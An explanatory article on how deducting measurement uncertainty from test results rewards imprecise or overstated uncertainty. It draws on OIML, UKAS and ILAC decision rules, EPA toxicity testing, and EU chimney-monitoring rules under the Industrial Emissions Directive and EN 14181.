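# Incentives to inflate measurement uncertainty when doubt favors the regulated party

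## Measurement uncertainty and the benefit of the doubt

Many laws set numerical limits, such as on the mercury in waste water, the dust from a chimney, or the speed of a car. Because no measurement is exact, enforcing these limits requires a rule for results that fall close to them. In many fields, the authority gives the regulated party the benefit of the doubt by deducting the measurement's uncertainty from the result and finding a breach only if the remainder is still over the limit. This protects people from penalties based only on an instrument's error, but it can also reward imprecision, because a less precise measurement leads to a larger deduction.

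The vocabulary for this subject comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and much of it from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which seven international organizations created in 1997. The committee's guide to pass-or-fail decisions, JCGM 106, is also published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), the intergovernmental body that tries to align countries' measurement laws. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), also known as LAB 48, is a plainer companion for working laboratories from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses whether British laboratories are competent.

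### The result and the doubt around it

A limit value is the level that a quantity may not exceed. It applies to the true value, the amount actually present, which nobody can observe. A laboratory has only a measured value, which is an estimate. One of OIML's examples is a waste water limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per liter. A sample that truly holds 9.9 complies with that limit even if the instrument reads 10.3. An error in the other direction can make a sample that breaches the limit appear to comply.

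The gap between the measured and true values is the error, which has two components. Random error changes from one reading to the next, because the detector flickers or the sample is a little uneven. Averaging repeated readings reduces it, and the mean of four independent readings has about half the random error of a single one. Bias, or systematic error, pushes every reading the same way. Suppose a sampling tube soaks up a tenth of the pollutant on its way to the instrument. When the true level is 108, the instrument will read about 97 however often the technician repeats the test. Only a comparison with something of known value reveals the bias.

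A laboratory should correct for any bias it knows about, and OIML assumes it has done so for every significant effect it recognizes. Unrecognized bias is more troublesome because it can cause a breach to be missed under any rule for handling uncertainty, and the laboratory's stated uncertainty may not reflect it. For this reason, the performance figures for a validated test method usually cover precision (how closely repeated results agree) and trueness (how close their average is to the correct value) separately.

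After correcting for known bias, the laboratory estimates the remaining uncertainty. The standard uncertainty, written u, is the spread of values that the measurement could reasonably give, expressed as a standard deviation. OIML gives the example of a laboratory that screens livestock for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use as a growth promoter. Some animals produce it naturally, so the legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per liter instead of zero. The laboratory adds nandrolone to ten clean samples to bring them near the threshold, then measures each one. The results have a standard deviation of 0.20 micrograms per liter. The laboratory finds no significant bias, and random scatter outweighs every other source of uncertainty, so it uses 0.20 as its standard uncertainty.

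Reports usually give a larger figure, the expanded uncertainty U = k × u, where the coverage factor k is usually 2. With k = 2, if the possible values follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within U of the result with a probability of about 95%. A report of "108 ± 10" with k = 2 means that u is 5 and the true value probably lies between 98 and 118.

"95% confidence" can mean two different things, and the difference matters near a limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 5% of the probability, half below it and half above, and its coverage factor is 1.96. Only values above an upper limit are breaches, so an inspector who wants to be 95% sure that the true value exceeds the limit can put the whole 5% on the lower side, which reduces the factor to 1.645. With u = 5, the two-sided factor gives an allowance of 9.8 and the one-sided factor gives 8.2. Against a limit of 100, a result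 of 108.5 is a breach if the authority deducts 8.2 but not if it deducts 9.8, although an official could describe either deduction as "95%". The usual k = 2 gives a larger allowance than either, and corresponds to about 97.7% confidence when applied to one side.

### Three decision rules

If a plant has a limit value of 100, a measured value of 108 and an expanded uncertainty of 10, whether it passes depends on the decision rule, which states how to turn a result and its uncertainty into a verdict. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory that issues such verdicts to agree on the rule with its customer beforehand, unless the law or specification already contains one.

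Under the subtraction rule, the inspector subtracts the uncertainty of 10 from the result of 108 and gets 98, which is below the limit of 100, so there is no finding of breach. Under simple acceptance, the inspector compares 108 with 100 directly, and the plant fails. Under a proof-of-conformity rule, the result plus the uncertainty must not exceed the limit. That sum is 118, so the plant fails again. It would have needed a result of 90 or less to pass.

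OIML calls the subtraction rule "guarded rejection" and the proof-of-conformity rule "guarded acceptance". Both use a guard band, which is the gap between the limit and the cut-off that the inspector applies. *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (Williams and Magnusson, 2021) recommends guard bands to improve the probability of either correct acceptance or correct rejection, though raising one lowers the other.

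The subtraction rule can pass a plant despite rather strong evidence that it exceeded the limit. A result of 108 with a standard uncertainty of 5 is 1.6 standard uncertainties above a limit of 100. If the errors are normal and the inspector knew almost nothing about the plant beforehand, the probability that the true value exceeds 100 is about 94.5%, or odds of roughly 17 to 1. A long record of readings around 80 would lower those odds, and OIML sets out how to combine such prior knowledge with a new result. A pass under the subtraction rule means only that the authority has not proved a breach, so it means much less than a pass under a proof-of-conformity rule, though a register may list both as "compliant".

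Used on its own, simple acceptance can pass an item that is probably outside the permitted range, even though the rule seems neutral. UKAS gives an example in which the permitted range is −1 to +1 and the measured value is 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item is almost certainly within the range. If it is 10, the probability is 8%, but simple acceptance still passes the item. UKAS concludes that a rule that takes no account of uncertainty is not a valid decision rule under ISO/IEC 17025, even if the customer asks for it. The remedy is to add a maximum permissible uncertainty. In one UKAS example, a vehicle passes a weight limit of 2,200 kg only if the reading is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. Everything else fails, including a light vehicle weighed on a poor scale. Officials who verify measuring instruments have used a similar condition, requiring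 an expanded uncertainty of at most one third of the error that the law permits in the instrument.

A laboratory can also report more than a simple pass or fail. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), the world association of accreditation bodies, describes a scheme with four verdicts. (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over ILAC's role in January 2026, and UKAS (2026) lists its edition of the guidelines as technically equivalent.) With a limit of 100 and a guard band of 10, results up to 90 pass, results from 90 to 100 are a "conditional pass", results from 100 to 110 are a "conditional fail", and results above 110 fail. The example result of 108 is a conditional fail. That verdict reflects the uncertainty, but an authority that must either impose a penalty or leave the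 plant alone still has to decide how to treat conditional results.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

An inspector can raise a false alarm by finding a breach at a plant that was within the limit, or miss a breach by passing a plant that was over it. The table gives the probability of each error under the three rules, assuming a limit of 100, an expanded uncertainty of 10, and normally distributed measurement errors with no bias.

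| Decision rule | The plant fails if the result is above | False alarm: chance that a plant truly at 95 fails | Missed breach: chance that a plant truly at 105 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 110 | 0.1% | 84% |
| Simple acceptance | 100 | 16% | 16% |
| Proof of conformity | 90 | 84% | 0.1% |

For a given uncertainty, no cut-off lowers the risks in both columns at once. Raising it reduces the plant's risk but increases everyone else's, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a better measurement reduces both risks, so OIML treats test design as a balance between the cost of more precision and the value of the added information.

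Metrologists call the risk of a false alarm the producer's risk, because the producer is left with goods that failed a test they should have passed. The risk of a missed breach is the consumer's risk, because the buyer relies on something defective. ILAC reasons that the recipient of a verdict specifies the rule and therefore takes the risk. This reasoning fits a factory that sends in its pressure gauges for calibration, but it fits pollution law badly. A false alarm harms the plant's owner through a fine, a shutdown or a damaged reputation, while a missed breach harms people who drink the water or breathe the air, who had no part in choosing the rule and may never learn that a test took place.

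Regulators often subtract an allowance for measurement uncertainty from a reading before comparing it with the limit, because a finding of breach has to survive a challenge from the person it accuses. OIML notes that authorities often use this approach, called guarded rejection, when they want clear evidence of an exceedance before they act against someone. In its example, a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the speed it shows, the limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a speeding ticket that may end in court. One-sided confidence of 99.9% requires a factor of 3.09, so the cut-off v must satisfy v − 3.09 × 0.02v = 100. This gives a little under 107 km/h, and OIML sets the threshold at 107. A driver clocked at 105 km/h gets no ticket, although the probability that the driver was over the limit is about 99%.

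By letting that driver go, the police make their other accusations harder to dispute. Williams (2008) observes that uncertainty in compliance tests often leads to controversy over whether the decision was correct. An accused driver's obvious defense is that the radar might have been wrong. That defense is weak when the police have already deducted the radar's plausible error, so the driver has to argue instead that they did not estimate the error properly.

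The argument for giving the regulated party the benefit of the doubt comes from the law of evidence and fairness to the accused, not from metrology. OIML describes the choice of limits and cut-offs as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. Where a missed breach could kill someone and a false alarm leads only to a second test, the same reasoning favors requiring proof of conformity.

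An authority that subtracts uncertainty must also decide whose uncertainty to use. In the nandrolone example, the laboratory uses its own. Because ten samples give only a rough idea of the scatter, it raises the one-sided factor from 1.645 to 1.83, then multiplies it by its standard uncertainty of 0.20 to get a guard band of 0.37. It treats an animal as suspect and sends the sample for confirmation only if the result is at least 2.37 micrograms per liter. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's 2014 rules for athletes' samples, which ILAC cites, the agency sets a maximum acceptable standard uncertainty, usually from the results of many laboratories in its quality assessment rounds. It multiplies this by 1.645 and adds the product to the threshold, so every laboratory applies the same cut-off, however precise its own instruments are. ILAC explains that regulators often take uncertainty into account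 indirectly in this way so that the verdict does not depend on each laboratory's own guard band.

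## Why imprecise measurement pays when uncertainty is subtracted

If each laboratory deducts its own uncertainty, the laboratory with the least precise measurement gives its customer the highest cut-off. How much this helps the customer depends on how far the true level is from the limit.

Call the true level m, the limit value L, the standard uncertainty u and the deduction U. Assume again that the errors are normal and the method has no bias. The inspector finds a breach if the result is above L + U. That cut-off lies (L + U − m)/u standard uncertainties above the true level, so the probability of a finding is

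P(breach finding) = Φ((m − L − U)/u)

Φ(z) is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean. Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is 16%. A plant whose true level is exactly at the cut-off therefore has a 50% chance of a finding.

The probability that a plant fails depends on the standard uncertainty, u, which determines how widely the results scatter and, if the deduction is a multiple of u, where the cut-off lies. The table gives this probability under three rules with a limit of 100, for one plant whose true value is 115 and another whose true value is 85.

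| Rule | True level | u = 5 | u = 10 | u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 2u from the result | 115 | 84% | 31% | 11% |
| Deduct 2u from the result | 85 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deduct a fixed 20 from the result | 115 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Deduct a fixed 20 from the result | 85 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Add 2u to the result (proof of conformity) | 115 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
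| Add 2u to the result (proof of conformity) | 85 | 16% | 69% | 89% |

### A deduction that grows with the uncertainty

With the usual coverage factor of 2, the deduction is 2u and the formula becomes Φ((m − L)/u − 2). The plant at 115 is 15 over the limit. If u is 5, the excess is three standard uncertainties, one more than the inspector deducts, so the probability of a finding is 84%. If u is 10, the same emissions exceed the limit by only 1.5 standard uncertainties, and the probability drops to 31%. At u = 20 it is 11%.

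More noise would push the probability lower still, toward Φ(−2), or 2.3%. A plant exactly at the limit faces a 2.3% risk whatever the precision of the test. A plant below the limit faces a smaller risk, but noise raises it. At a true level of 95, the risk of a false finding is 0.1% with u = 5, 0.6% with u = 10 and 1.2% with u = 20. Real noise therefore helps only a plant that is over the limit. It raises a compliant plant's risk by at most 2.3 percentage points per test, while increasing u from 5 to 20 lowers the risk for the plant at 115 by 73 points.

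A plant can use the same arithmetic to pollute more. Suppose its manager will accept a 16% risk of a finding at each test. That risk corresponds to a true level of L + u, one standard uncertainty below the cut-off. With L at 100, the plant can run at 105 if u is 5, at 110 if u is 10 and at 120 if u is 20. Each extra unit of standard uncertainty lets the plant emit one more unit at the same risk.

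None of this matters much to a plant far from the limit. At a true level of 200, the probability of a finding is 99.9% even with u = 20. Lewandowski and Woodfield, an official of the UK's Environment Agency and a consultant, make the same point in *Measurement uncertainty*, a paper on enforcing emission limits. They write that the allowance is critical for a process operating close to its limit and less important for one well above or below it.

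### A fixed deduction

If the authority instead deducts 20 from every result, whoever did the test, u no longer affects the cut-off and the probability of a finding becomes Φ((m − 120)/u). The plant at 115 then does better with a more precise laboratory, because its risk of a finding is 16% when u = 5, 31% when u = 10 and 40% when u = 20.

The drawback of a fixed deduction is that it raises the working limit from 100 to 120. With a very precise instrument, a plant at 115 can be almost sure of passing every test while emitting 15% more than the law allows. Noise still helps plants, but only those whose true level is above 120, rather than all those above 100. At a true level of 125, the probability of a finding is 84% with u = 5 and 60% with u = 20.

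Simple acceptance is the same rule with a deduction of zero. Noise then harms a plant at 95, raising its risk of failing from 16% at u = 5 to 40% at u = 20. It helps a plant at 115, but only lowers that plant's risk from 99.9% to 77%. In one of OIML's examples of simple acceptance, better measurement benefits the producer most. A factory makes parts that must lie between two limits, and its output varies around the middle of that range with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range. Cutting its expanded uncertainty from a quarter of the range to a twentieth lowers the risk of rejecting a good part from about 1.5% to 0.07%, and the risk of accepting a bad part from about 0.1% to 0.04%.

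A fixed deduction also lets the authority offset the leniency when it writes the limit. If it wants to act on true levels above 100, it can write 80 into the permit and deduct 20. It cannot do this when each laboratory deducts its own uncertainty, because no single limit offsets a deduction of 10 for one plant and 40 for its neighbor. EU law combines the two approaches for chimneys by setting a ceiling on the deduction. A plant gains from noisier measurement until its deduction reaches the ceiling, and beyond that the deduction is fixed.

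### Proof of conformity

If the plant must show that its result plus 2u is within the limit, it fails with probability Φ((m − L)/u + 2), and noise hurts the plant that complies. A plant at 85 passes 84% of the time if u is 5, 31% if u is 10, and 11% if u is 20. An inspector who deducts 2u finds a breach at 115 with the same probabilities, because the two rules are symmetric about the limit. A plant above the limit gains almost nothing from noise, since its chance of passing stays below 2.3% as long as the laboratory reports its uncertainty honestly.

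In *The importance of measurement uncertainty during testing*, Dowson explains that a measuring instrument whose measured value is near the edge of the tolerance may meet a standard when a precise laboratory tests it but fail at a laboratory with much larger uncertainties. Dowson concludes that laboratories are partly responsible for reducing their uncertainties.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a version of this rule in waste water testing. In a whole effluent toxicity test, a laboratory exposes organisms such as water fleas or minnows to diluted waste water and compares their survival, growth or reproduction with those of a control group. The traditional analysis assumes that the two groups respond equally, and the discharger fails only if the data contradict this. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document*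 (2010) identifies two resulting errors. A laboratory using a very precise test can declare waste water toxic because of a tiny difference with no biological importance, and when a test is very imprecise, toxic waste water passes because even a large difference is not statistically significant.

Both errors give dischargers a reason to measure imprecisely. The traditional hypothesis is "no difference at all", so any real effect counts against the discharger, however small, and noise helps even a plant whose waste water does negligible harm, by hiding that harm. EPA's alternative defines how much harm is too much and starts from the hypothesis that the waste water does that much harm. The discharger has to show that the organisms' average response is more than 75% of the control group's for long-term effects, and more than 80% for short-term survival. EPA used more than 2,000 real test results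 and more than a million simulations to choose error rates. It wanted the test to catch unacceptable toxicity at least 75% of the time, and to fail no more than 5% of samples whose average effect is 10% or less.

Suppose individual results in a water flea test have a standard deviation of 20% of the control average, and the waste water truly reduces reproduction by 10%, which EPA considers acceptable. EPA allows a 20% chance of passing toxic waste water in this test. On a normal approximation, the discharger passes about 64% of the time with 4 replicates in each group, 85% with 10 and 97% with 20. More replicates cost money, but they make acceptable waste water more likely to pass, which EPA calls a positive incentive to produce good data. The discharger has to choose the number of replicates before the test, because they can't be added afterward.

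EPA offers the method as an option alongside the traditional analysis and still teaches it in *Module 6* (2024), a unit in its online training course. The main objection is the risk that dischargers will wrongly fail. The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False Permit Violations* criticizes the method for presuming that every sample is toxic until someone proves otherwise with high statistical confidence. The water flea example supports this objection, since more than a third of acceptable samples fail with 4 replicates. But the discharger can lower that failure rate by paying for a better test. Under the traditional analysis, people downstream bear the consequences of a poor test and cannot improve it.

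Requiring proof of conformity also creates an incentive to declare too small an uncertainty. A plant at 95 with a true standard uncertainty of 10 passes 7% of the time if its laboratory declares that uncertainty honestly. If the laboratory declares 2 instead, the cut-off rises from 80 to 96 and the plant passes 54% of the time. Regulators who reverse the burden of proof therefore need to check for understated uncertainties as carefully as they would otherwise check for inflated ones.

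### Ways to gain from the deduction

The simplest way for a plant above its limit to gain is to choose a noisier method. For stack measurements of nitrogen oxides, Lewandowski and Woodfield list typical uncertainties, at 95% confidence, of 12% for chemiluminescent analyzers, 15% for infrared and 20% for electrochemical. If these are percentages of a limit of 100, a reading must exceed 112, 115 or 120, respectively, to count as a violation. A plant truly at 115 then has a 69% chance of being found in violation with a chemiluminescent analyzer, 50% with an infrared one and 31% with an electrochemical one.

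The uncertainty figures for metals run from 50% to 200%. If the inspector deducts 50% of the measured result, the result has to be more than twice the limit to prove a breach. If the inspector deducts 100% or more, nothing remains, so no result can prove a breach.

Lighea Speziale of Seeds Consulting and Rod Robinson of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, raised the problem in Envirotech Online, a trade publication, in 2022. They note that some authorities cap uncertainty at a set share of the emission limit value, such as 10%, which stops users of poor methods from benefiting. Without such a cap, they write, a plant would in theory find it easier to comply by using a laboratory whose uncertainty was 50% of the limit, and this could encourage a preference for poorly performing laboratories. In the terms used above, a plant at 115 would have an 84% chance of a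 finding with an expanded uncertainty of 10 and an 8% chance with one of 50. Speziale and Robinson give no example of a plant that chose its laboratory for this reason. They also warn that policy makers cannot set a maximum permissible uncertainty without regard to what instruments can achieve.

Taking fewer samples has the same effect as using a noisier method and costs less. If single readings have a standard deviation of 20 and their errors are independent, the average of 16 readings has a standard uncertainty of 5, the average of 4 has 10, and one reading has 20. A plant at 115 that pays for one reading instead of 16 cuts its chance of a finding from 84% to 11%. The same reasoning applies to tests that count successes and failures, such as those for AI systems, with the binomial distribution in place of the normal one.

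A laboratory can also declare a larger uncertainty than its real one. The real scatter s still determines how widely the results spread, but the deduction depends on the declared uncertainty u, so the probability of a finding is Φ((m − L − 2u)/s).

| Real scatter (s) | Declared uncertainty (u) | Finding at a true level of 115 | Finding at a true level of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 84% | 0.1% |
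| 10 | 10 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 69% | 7% |

The plant at 115 gains more from doubling its declared uncertainty while keeping the same instrument than from using a noisier one. The compliant plant gains too, because the higher declared figure raises the cut-off without adding scatter to the readings. So every plant has a reason to welcome an overstated uncertainty, including those that would lose from a worse instrument. Speziale and Robinson note that the preference for poor laboratories becomes more of an issue when the declared uncertainty is overly conservative.

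A laboratory can overstate its uncertainty without committing fraud. It combines sources of uncertainty by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so sources of 3 and 4 give 5. If a cautious analyst raises the first from 3 to 9, the total becomes 9.8 and the deduction nearly doubles. Lewandowski and Woodfield list considered judgment among the accepted ways to estimate an uncertainty, though they call it the least defensible. Campden BRI's *Uncertainty of measurement*, guidance from a British food research organization, notes that different people can reach different but reasonable figures for the same performance, and that the larger one may come from the more careful estimate. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a large figure alone whether the laboratory measures poorly, estimates carefully or is helping the regulated party. For automatic monitors on chimneys, there was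 also no agreed figure for comparison. Envirotech Online's *Improving uncertainty values for AMS results* summarizes a 2023 conference talk by Robinson on why proper uncertainty values for these monitors' results were still lacking.

The last way to gain is to use a method that reads low, which is a different fault from noise. Suppose the limit is 100, the true level is 115, the scatter is 5 and the method reads 10 too low. The results center on 105, and with a deduction of 10 the chance of finding a violation drops from 84% to 16%. Bias also helps the plant under proof of conformity, where a plant at 95 passes 16% of the time with an unbiased method and 84% with the biased one. A ceiling on uncertainty does not catch the bias, because the laboratory's figure for its scatter can be small and accurate.

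Increasing the stated uncertainty to account for bias can make a violation even harder to find. Speziale and Robinson argue that when a permit leaves the choice of standard method open, the uncertainty of a result should include the systematic differences between the methods. This soundly describes what is known about the true value. But suppose the laboratory in the last example combines a standard uncertainty of 10 for these differences with its own 5. The total is 11.2, the cut-off rises to about 122, and its results still center on 105. The plant benefits from both the low reading and the allowance for it, and its chance of being found in violation is under 0.1%.

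### What weakens the incentive

Plants are rarely tested only once. If a plant's true level is 115 and its laboratory has u = 20, each test has an 11% chance of a finding, but twelve independent tests in a year have a 74% chance of producing at least one. Repeated testing also makes imprecise measurement riskier for a compliant plant. At a true level of 95, the chance of at least one false finding in twelve tests is about 14% with u = 20, compared with 1.6% with u = 5. A manager who expects monthly tests and whose plant is usually within the limit has a good reason to pay for precision.

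The authority can also combine the results. The average of sixteen tests with u = 20 has a standard uncertainty of 5, so the chance of a finding at 115 returns to 84%. This works only if the errors are independent, because a calibration fault common to all sixteen tests would not average out. The authority must also average the readings before deducting the uncertainty, because a deduction taken from every reading does not shrink with averaging. With a true level of 105 and a deduction of 10 from each daily result, the annual average comes out at 95, although averaging 365 results removes nearly all of the random error. Lewandowski and Woodfield object to this practice because it biases annual averages and emission inventories.

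A milder proposal gives the operator the benefit of the doubt on a single result close to the limit, but the authority tests more often as results approach a clear breach. If the results keep exceeding the limit, it progressively withdraws the benefit. An authority can also refuse to give a verdict on an imprecise measurement. In an example from UKAS, the limit is a pressure of 120 kilopascals. An item passes at 120 or less and fails above 130, but only if the expanded uncertainty is no more than 2 kilopascals. Every other result leads to a retest, so a noisy instrument gets the owner another test instead of a pass.

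Commercial pressure often discourages laboratories from stating large uncertainties. Campden BRI cites a 2010 observation by Breidbach and colleagues that clients will more likely than not choose laboratories that state narrower uncertainties. Most customers want to know what is in their product, and a laboratory that advertises a wide uncertainty looks incompetent to them. It may therefore be unwilling to declare one for the sake of the few customers close to a legal limit. This pressure is weaker on laboratories that mainly do compliance tests. Campden BRI adds that a narrow figure may reflect a less stringent estimate, so the market does not necessarily reward accuracy.

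A single sample or a simple instrument is usually cheaper, which adds to the incentive to measure imprecisely. But a plant that already has a good analyzer would have to pay for a worse one, and would lose information it uses to tell when a filter or scrubber is starting to fail and how much reagent to add. An operator with noisy data may also have to run the equipment harder to be sure of staying within the limit. Overstating the uncertainty avoids these problems, because the operator keeps the precise readings for running the plant and changes only the figure used for the deduction.

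All these restraints are weakest for a plant that operates slightly above its limit and undergoes few tests. Speziale and Robinson expected the revision of the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, which governs permits for large industrial plants, to move limits closer to the levels at which plants operate. Whether a plant passes would then depend on the size of the deduction in more cases.

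## Continuous chimney monitoring in the EU and its ceilings on uncertainty

For large industrial chimneys, the deduction comes from the annexes of the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). Under Annex V, most combustion plants with a rated thermal input of 100 megawatts or more must measure sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust continuously, and those that burn gas must also measure carbon monoxide. An automatic monitor in the chimney gives an average for every hour of operation. A deduction for uncertainty turns these hourly averages into "validated" averages, the only ones that count for compliance.

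### From a raw reading to a verdict

Under point 9 of the monitoring rules in Annex V, the 95% confidence interval of a single result at the emission limit value may not exceed 10% of the limit for carbon monoxide, 20% for sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and 30% for dust. Annex VI, which covers waste incinerators, has the same four ceilings and adds 30% for total organic carbon and 40% each for hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride. Point 10 of the Annex V rules defines validated averages as those that remain "after having subtracted the value of the confidence interval specified in point 9".

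Suppose a plant's limit for sulfur dioxide is 200 milligrams per cubic meter (mg/m3) and its monitor reads 235. Subtracting the maximum allowed uncertainty, which is 20% of the limit, or 40, gives a validated value of 195. A combustion plant in the European Union complies if, over a calendar year, no validated monthly average exceeds the limit, no validated daily average exceeds 110% of it, and 95% of validated hourly averages are no more than 200% of it.

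One hour at 235 would pass without any deduction, because the hourly condition allows 400. If the monitor read 235 all month, however, the raw averages would break both the daily condition of 220 and the monthly condition of 200. After the deduction, the validated average would be 195, which meets both conditions, so the plant would comply even though its readings were 17.5% above the limit.

| Condition, for a limit of 200 mg/m3 | Highest validated average allowed | Highest raw average that passes if the deduction is 40 | Highest raw average that passes if the deduction is 10 |
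|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 200 | 240 | 210 |
| Every day | 220 | 260 | 230 |
| 95% of hours | 400 | 440 | 410 |

For incinerators, the European Union applies the deduction to half-hourly averages, or 10-minute averages for carbon monoxide, and calculates daily averages from the results. Daily averages have no 10% margin. An incinerator with a hydrogen chloride limit of 10 mg/m3 can deduct up to 4 mg/m3, so a measured daily average of 13 can count as 9 and comply. Medium-sized combustion plants with continuous monitors also follow the Annex V rule.

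EU rules limit how long an operator can benefit from a monitor that keeps breaking down. A combustion plant must discard the data from any day on which it loses more than three hourly averages to malfunction or maintenance of the monitor. If it discards more than ten days in a year, the authority must require the operator to improve the monitor.

### Two readings of the same sentence

Point 10 leaves open how much to subtract. The only values in point 9 are the percentages, which suggests that every plant deducts the full ceiling. *Revision to the Quality Assurance Standard of Automated Measuring Systems EN14181* (Graham, 2015), written from the power industry's side, describes the deduction as an interval that the directive defines. But the percentages in point 9 are only upper limits on the interval of a measured result, so point 10 can also be read as telling a plant to deduct its own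 monitor's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is 10 in the sulfur dioxide example, the validated average is 225 and the plant breaks both the monthly and the daily condition.

If every plant deducts the ceiling, an operator gains nothing from a poor monitor, but every plant can average 240 against a limit of 200. If each plant deducts its own uncertainty, a plant with an uncertainty of 10 can average 210 and a plant at the ceiling can average 240, so the operator with the worse monitor may emit 14% more.

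Continuous monitoring makes this difference sharper than it is in a single test, because random errors average out over a month and the deduction does not. A month has about 720 hourly averages. If each has an expanded uncertainty of 40 mg/m3 and the errors are random and independent, the expanded uncertainty of the monthly average is only about 1.5 mg/m3, but the deduction is still 40. A plant that truly emits 230 all month will therefore almost certainly pass with this monitor, at about 190 after the deduction, and almost certainly fail with one whose uncertainty is 10, at about 220.

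However, part of a monitor's uncertainty comes from its calibration and does not average out, so a deduction for it is as justified for a monthly average as for an hourly one. The directive does not give separate figures for calibration error and the error that does average out.

### How EN 14181 keeps monitors under the ceiling

Plants must check their monitors under European standards, chiefly EN 14181, *Stationary source emissions*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2014). ISO (2023) has adopted the text unchanged as ISO 20181. Since 2014, EN 14181 has used the term "maximum permissible uncertainty" for the directive's ceiling, which is calculated at the daily limit. For an incinerator with a daily sulfur dioxide limit of 50 mg/m3, the ceiling is 10 mg/m3.

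The first stage, QAL1 (quality assurance level 1), is certification of the instrument type before a plant buys it. Graham says the certified uncertainty should be below 75% of the maximum permissible uncertainty, which is 7.5 in this example. The remaining quarter is for the instruments that measure oxygen, water vapor, temperature and pressure, which the plant needs to convert its readings to standard conditions.

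The second stage, QAL2, takes place at the plant. An accredited laboratory measures the chimney gas with the standard reference method, the prescribed method for checking others, while the monitor measures the same gas. The laboratory collects at least 15 pairs of results over at least three days and fits a straight line to them, y = a + bx, where x is the monitor's reading and y is the reference result. From then on, the plant reports the value of y that the line gives for each reading. The Irish EPA's *Air Guidance Note on the Implementation of I.S. EN 14181 (AG3)* (2021) requires a new calibration every three years for incinerators and every five for large combustion plants, or sooner after a failed check or a major change.

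QAL2 includes a variability test, which a monitor passes if

s_D ≤ k_v × (p × L)/1.96

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the paired results, L is the daily limit, p is the directive's percentage and k_v is 0.976 for 15 pairs. Dividing by 1.96 converts the ceiling from an expanded to a standard uncertainty. With L = 50 mg/m3 and p = 20%, the monitor passes if s_D is at most 4.98 mg/m3.

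The third stage, QAL3, is the operator's regular check for drift. Staff feed the monitor a gas containing none of the pollutant and another with a known concentration, then plot the readings on a control chart. The chart's alarm limit may not exceed half the maximum permissible uncertainty, or 5 in this example. Once a year, an accredited laboratory also takes a smaller set of parallel measurements, typically five, to check that the calibration line is still valid.

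### What an operator can influence

All these tests check only whether a monitor is within the ceiling, so one far below it gets the same pass as one just below it. This is harmless where every plant deducts the ceiling, but where plants deduct their own uncertainty, the operator gains most from a monitor that only just passes. The figure an operator would influence to get that result is usually s_D.

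The operator hires the laboratory. Graham notes that the standard attributes any scatter between the two sets of results to the plant's monitor. Suppose the monitor is perfect but the laboratory's results scatter with a standard deviation of 4 mg/m3. Then s_D is also 4 and the monitor passes. The plant's declared expanded uncertainty is 7.8 mg/m3, all of it from the laboratory.

Keeping an outlier can also inflate the uncertainty. Suppose 15 pairs have differences with a standard deviation of 3, and a sixteenth pair differs from their average by 12. Including the sixteenth pair raises s_D to 4.2 and the expanded uncertainty from 5.9 to 8.2. *Monitoring stack emissions*, the Environment Agency's statutory guidance for England on EN 14181, allows a laboratory to reject a pair whose difference is more than two standard deviations from the average difference, but the laboratory has to give reasons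 for the pairs it removes. Requiring reasons is a sensible protection against an operator who wants a failing monitor to pass, but an operator who wants a larger deduction benefits when the laboratory leaves the bad pair in.

The calibration line matters more to an operator than the scatter does, and it matters under both readings of the directive. If the laboratory's reference results are 10% too low, the monitor will report 10% too little until the next full calibration. Speziale and Robinson, in Envirotech Online, list this among the main sources of uncertainty and describe 15 repeats against a poor reference method setting a plant's calibration for three years. The annual check may miss the error if the same laboratory repeats it.

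Several rules limit this influence. Laboratories need accreditation both for the reference method and for EN 14181, and the Environment Agency forbids operators to deliberately alter the process to raise emissions during a calibration. It also wants the reference method's uncertainty to be below the legal ceiling, and ideally no more than half of it. In Ireland, laboratories must take part in a yearly exercise in which the EPA sends them a spreadsheet of measurements to process. The exercise tests their calculations but not their sampling, and a laboratory that fails can continue to work.

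### National differences

The directive's ceilings cover only some substances and some types of plant. Since its adoption, the EU has also published "best available techniques" conclusions, industry by industry, with ranges of emission levels that national authorities must use when setting permit limits. Speziale (2019), in *Puzzle piece 4*, a presentation to a workshop of three waste-industry associations, points out that these levels have no stated uncertainty. The EU bureau that drafts the conclusions held that the compliance rules for the new limits need not match those in the directive's annexes, and left them to the member states. The bureau's general guide to monitoring, *JRC Reference Report on Monitoring of Emissions to Air and Water* (Brinkmann, Both and colleagues, 2018), also leaves out compliance assessment, which its predecessor had covered.

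Deducting uncertainty also affects how strict the limits are. According to Speziale, the bureau collected plants' emission data for the waste incineration conclusions with no uncertainty subtracted. If officials derive a limit from raw readings and then compare it with reduced ones, the limit is looser than the data behind it by the amount of the deduction.

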